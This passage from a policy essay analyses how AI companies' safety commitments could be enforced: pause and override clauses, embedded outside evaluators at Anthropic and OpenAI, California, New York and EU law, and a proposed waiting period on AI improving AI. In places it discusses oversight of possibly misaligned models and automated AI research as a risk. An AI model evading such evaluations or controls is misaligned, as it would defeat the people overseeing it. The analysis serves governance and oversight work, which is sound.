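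The World Trade Organization has such a clause for surges of imports that seriously injure an industry. President George W. Bush used it in March 2002 to impose tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel for three years. In November 2003, the organisation's judges ruled that the United States had not met the conditions. The European Union was ready to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December. The ruling helped end the tariffs, but only after about 20 months, and an AI company would release several new models in that time.

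Suppose the company in the earlier model can use an exception instead of pausing, breaching its policy or rewriting it. Suppose also that rewriting costs too much to be an option and that a breach has an expected cost of $900 million. The table shows what the company does at different prices for an exception, in millions of dollars.

| Cost of pausing | No exception | Exception costs 50 | Exception costs 600 | Exception costs 1,000 |
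|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | pauses | uses it | pauses | pauses |
| 800 | pauses | uses it | uses it | pauses |
| 2,000 | breaches | uses it | uses it | breaches |

If a public exception costs the company 600, the company no longer pauses when a pause would cost 800. However, it now makes a public, temporary exception in the case where it would otherwise have broken its commitment. This tradeoff is worthwhile if many of the expensive pauses would be false alarms, and it would be better if exceptions cost more when the danger was real. Requiring a published reason has some of this effect, because a company with evidence that a test was faulty can defend itself more easily than one without.

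### A clause with a halt, an override and an expiry date

The clause below reuses the invented test for biological weapons, in which an outside laboratory gives 40 untrained people the model and a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. The numbers are again illustrative.

- *Trigger.* Five or more of the 40 people finish the task.
- *Halt.* Within 24 hours, the company's systems automatically cut off all access to the model, except for the outside testers and the staff working on its safeguards. The halt ends if outside experts try for 200 hours to extract dangerous advice and fail, or if fewer than five people finish in a single retest with a new group of 40.
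- *Override.* Two-thirds of the directors, not counting the chief executive, may let internal work resume if they have evidence that the test was faulty. Customers still can't use the model. The company must publish the evidence and each director's vote before work resumes. Lost revenue and a rival's launch are not valid reasons.
- *Expiry.* The override lapses after 60 days, and the halt returns unless one of the two tests has ended it. The board can't override the halt twice for the same model.

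The first case is a false alarm, in which the model's true success rate is 5 percent but five people happen to finish. The company halts work the next day. Within the following week, it discovers that two of the five had hidden their laboratory training. The directors publish this evidence and vote to resume internal work, which restarts two weeks after the halt began. A retest takes another 45 days, two people finish, and the halt ends permanently. If each day of the halt costs $5 million, the company loses about $70 million instead of the $295 million it would have lost by waiting for the retest.

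If all five volunteers had been truly untrained and the result was just bad luck, the override would not have helped, because the directors would have had no evidence of a fault. The company would have had to wait, which is expensive. But if a board could override a result because it looked unlucky, it could override almost any result.

Suppose the alarm is true. The model's success rate is 25 percent, 11 people finish, and a rival is about to launch. The company finds that two of the 11 had laboratory training, but excluding them still leaves nine, so any reader can see that the excuse fails. If the directors override the halt anyway, claiming that the task was too easy, a retest with the same task has about a 98 percent chance of reaching the trigger again. If it does, the halt resumes without another vote. By then the company has done some weeks of internal work but has released nothing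 to customers.

The limit of one retest matters most for less extreme models. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent has about a one-in-four chance of passing each retest. A company allowed three retests would have about a 60 percent chance of passing at least one.

This clause suits a danger that comes mainly from customers misusing the model. It would not work for automated AI research, where the internal work that the override permits is itself the danger, or for theft, which remains possible while staff are using the model. For those dangers, the override would have to permit only narrower work, such as repeating the disputed test.

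Because the override expires, the people who want to continue have to produce a better test result. Without an expiry date, anyone who thought the override was a mistake would have to persuade the board to reverse itself. But the clause still depends on directors to reject weak reasons, and nobody outside the company can stop them if they accept one.

### Letting outsiders look

An outsider could run the test, examine the board's reason or order the halt. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave outsiders more power to examine the company's work, but neither gave them the power to stop a model.

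According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company lets METR see information that Anthropic can't publish, and METR publishes evidence and conclusions about the risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

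The fullest account of the terms is *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), which is in Japanese. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has about the same publication rights as the middle tier but much wider access. Its team still can't normally see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic's models are built. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

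In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can refuse their requests to see more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

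| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, with listed exclusions | What each agreed assessment needs; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Conversations with staff | Encouraged | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff it has not pre-approved |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
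| Redaction | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential or non-public information |
| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes |
| Power to stop a model | No | No |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap. The firmest promise in OpenAI's framework is tied to its Critical thresholds, which apply while a model is still in development, when Transluce couldn't publish its results. Transluce can give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that helps only if the committee is willing to act on them.

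Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another unusual limit, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought its assessors credible, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

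Giving evaluators wider access doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more, because the more secrets they see, the more of their reasoning a company can legitimately want to remove. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, even though the reviewers concluded, as 春夏冬 reports, that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be more dangerous, rather than because the safeguards worked. But they had based the review solely on one internal report. METR's staff saw far more for the study of research speed that METR published in November, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

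Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Yet 春夏冬 reports that it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, because the pooled or public fund it would prefer does not exist. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support and fund evaluators.

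Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to governments' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. METR has similar access, but it can only publish, while bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it does. In the earlier model, publication raises q, the chance that outsiders agree a breach has occurred, but the company still weighs the expected penalty against the cost of a pause. A regulator that can block an AI model removes that choice, and the company must then comply, appeal or openly defy the law.

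A regulator's mistakes also do more harm. A company can reply publicly and carry on working if METR wrongly reports that its model has crossed a threshold, but it loses time if a regulator wrongly blocks the model. The power to block a model therefore needs stated reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal, much like the board's override. The regulator also needs a definite standard to enforce. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra warns that talk of auditing is running ahead of the science, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An auditor who must check whether safeguards are "sufficient" has to decide what counts as sufficient before judging whether the company has met that standard.

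### What the law could enforce in December 2026

Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few places had begun to require parts of it by law. By December, a company's duties depended heavily on where it did business.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
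| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus reporting of serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; powers to fine since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
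| White House accord | Companies signed in September 2026 | Work with outside auditors or evaluators | None; the accord is voluntary |

In California, only the attorney general can seek the fines. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company is carrying out its framework. A company that fails to follow its framework and publicly exaggerates its compliance can therefore break the law in two ways. But the law doesn't require any particular threshold or give the state the power to stop a model.

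European law comes closest to an outside judge with real power. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, a 3 percent fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. In the earlier model, that fine would be more than enough to change the outcome when a pause costs $400 million, if the company thought the Commission was likely to act.

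The White House accord, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, has no comparable force. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord sets no fine for failing to do so. The pledge is also loose enough to cover arrangements as different as METR's at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its programme as meeting the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

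### Does the law reward vague promises?

If the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework but doesn't specify what the framework must promise, the company's safest course is to promise little. The dispute over whether OpenAI's autonomy clause applied to its first High cyber model shows how much one ambiguous phrase can protect a company.

The fines give companies only a weak reason to be vague. Suppose a precise framework contains 20 checkable promises, and the company has a 5 percent chance of breaking each in a given year. It should expect one violation a year, costing at most $1 million, a tiny sum compared with the cost of developing a leading model. An investigation, a public finding of guilt and lawsuits that cite the finding could harm the company far more. Lawyers can point to these dangers when they advise a company to delete an exact promise, while the benefits of keeping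 it mostly go to people outside the company.

Companies can also keep their legally enforceable commitments separate from those they only announce. OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is separate from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's law. This may be reasonable, because the laws define catastrophe differently from the companies' own policies. But a court might not treat a company's best-known thresholds as legally binding.

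California's rule on amendments wouldn't necessarily prevent a last-minute change either, because a company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish its reasons. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its insider footnote and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. If the law had applied then, Anthropic could have published its explanation three weeks after releasing the model.

Lawmakers could remove much of the incentive for vagueness by setting minimum contents for safety commitments. The European code is a step towards this, since it calls on signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory that writes only "appropriate safeguards" would have trouble showing that it had defined such tiers. Courts could also interpret ambiguous wording against the company that chose it, as they often do with insurance policies. Judges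 might resist, however, because they are usually reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule.

A vague framework would, however, offer a company little protection from liability for accidents, because a court deciding whether it had been negligent would ask whether it took reasonable care. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that new legislation should not weaken this liability and that complying with the legislation should not excuse a company. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns and so has too little incentive to prevent one.

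Anthropic now argues that disclosure laws are not enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the company's own proposals.

### A speed limit measured in days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined five elements he wants in such a federal law: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and thresholds that block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. The thresholds would turn if-then commitments into law. Anthropic had withdrawn its own unilateral promise to pause nine months earlier, and the proposal is consistent with the company's argument that it couldn't hold back alone.

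The speed limit is the most novel element, because its response is a wait of a fixed number of days. Under the wording quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Unlike the board in the worked clause, the agency would use its discretion to tighten the rule and would have no launch to protect.

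A fixed 60-day wait avoids many of the problems with Anthropic's doubling threshold, because nobody has to estimate how much AI contributes to research or prove that a particular model is dangerous. Sixty days also means the same thing to every company, which makes it easier for rivals to trust one another. However, the wait delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

The wait would delay research by less than its full length each time, because the company could keep using its previous model. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one and the wait lasts *w* days, the time lost is:

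w × (1 − 1/k)

If a new model is 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait loses 20 days per generation and a 90-day wait loses 30, or four to six months over six generations. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence with a much more detailed forecasting model, and they too attribute the small effect to continued research with the previous model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Both estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

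Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company calls it an experiment and exempts work on safety and security. Gould and Bostock put its effect on superintelligence at 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer almost too inadequate for words. Häggström assumes that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

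These figures measure only how much later dangerous models would arrive. A wait could also give outsiders time to find a problem before a model helps build its successor. Sixty days would be enough for an assessment like Transluce's six-week pilot but only half as long as Apollo's four months. Fourteen days would be too short for either. Anthropic's evaluators are already inside the company, so they might need less time.

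Setting a precise number of days also leaves it unclear which new models trigger the wait. If each version is only 5 percent better at research than the last, a company could argue that none has "significantly greater capabilities", though 15 such steps would double the speed of research. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement. A law would also have to specify whether a company may use a model that is still in training, and what counts as safety research when a better debugging tool helps with both safety and capabilities. An agency could publish a fixed test for when the wait starts and have an outside evaluator run it, but that would bring back the difficulties of measuring capability.

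Mowshowitz doubts the plan's premise that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which he thinks Amodei asserts without really arguing for. If the premise is true, a few extra months of testing and security work could be very valuable, but if researchers don't yet know how to control much more capable models, waiting two or three months per generation won't be enough. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary and that this probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

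The default at the end of a waiting period matters as much as the period's length. In the worked clause, work stops again after 60 days unless a test has ended the halt. Under Amodei's speed limit, the company may start using the new model to improve future ones after 60 days unless the agency steps in. The agency would have to gather evidence and make a decision that could survive a challenge within those 60 days, probably against a company that knew far more about the model. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but expects its judgements to be contested, given the state of the science. If the law instead required the company to wait until an evaluator had finished a specified set of tests, a slow or inconclusive assessment would delay the company rather than let it proceed.
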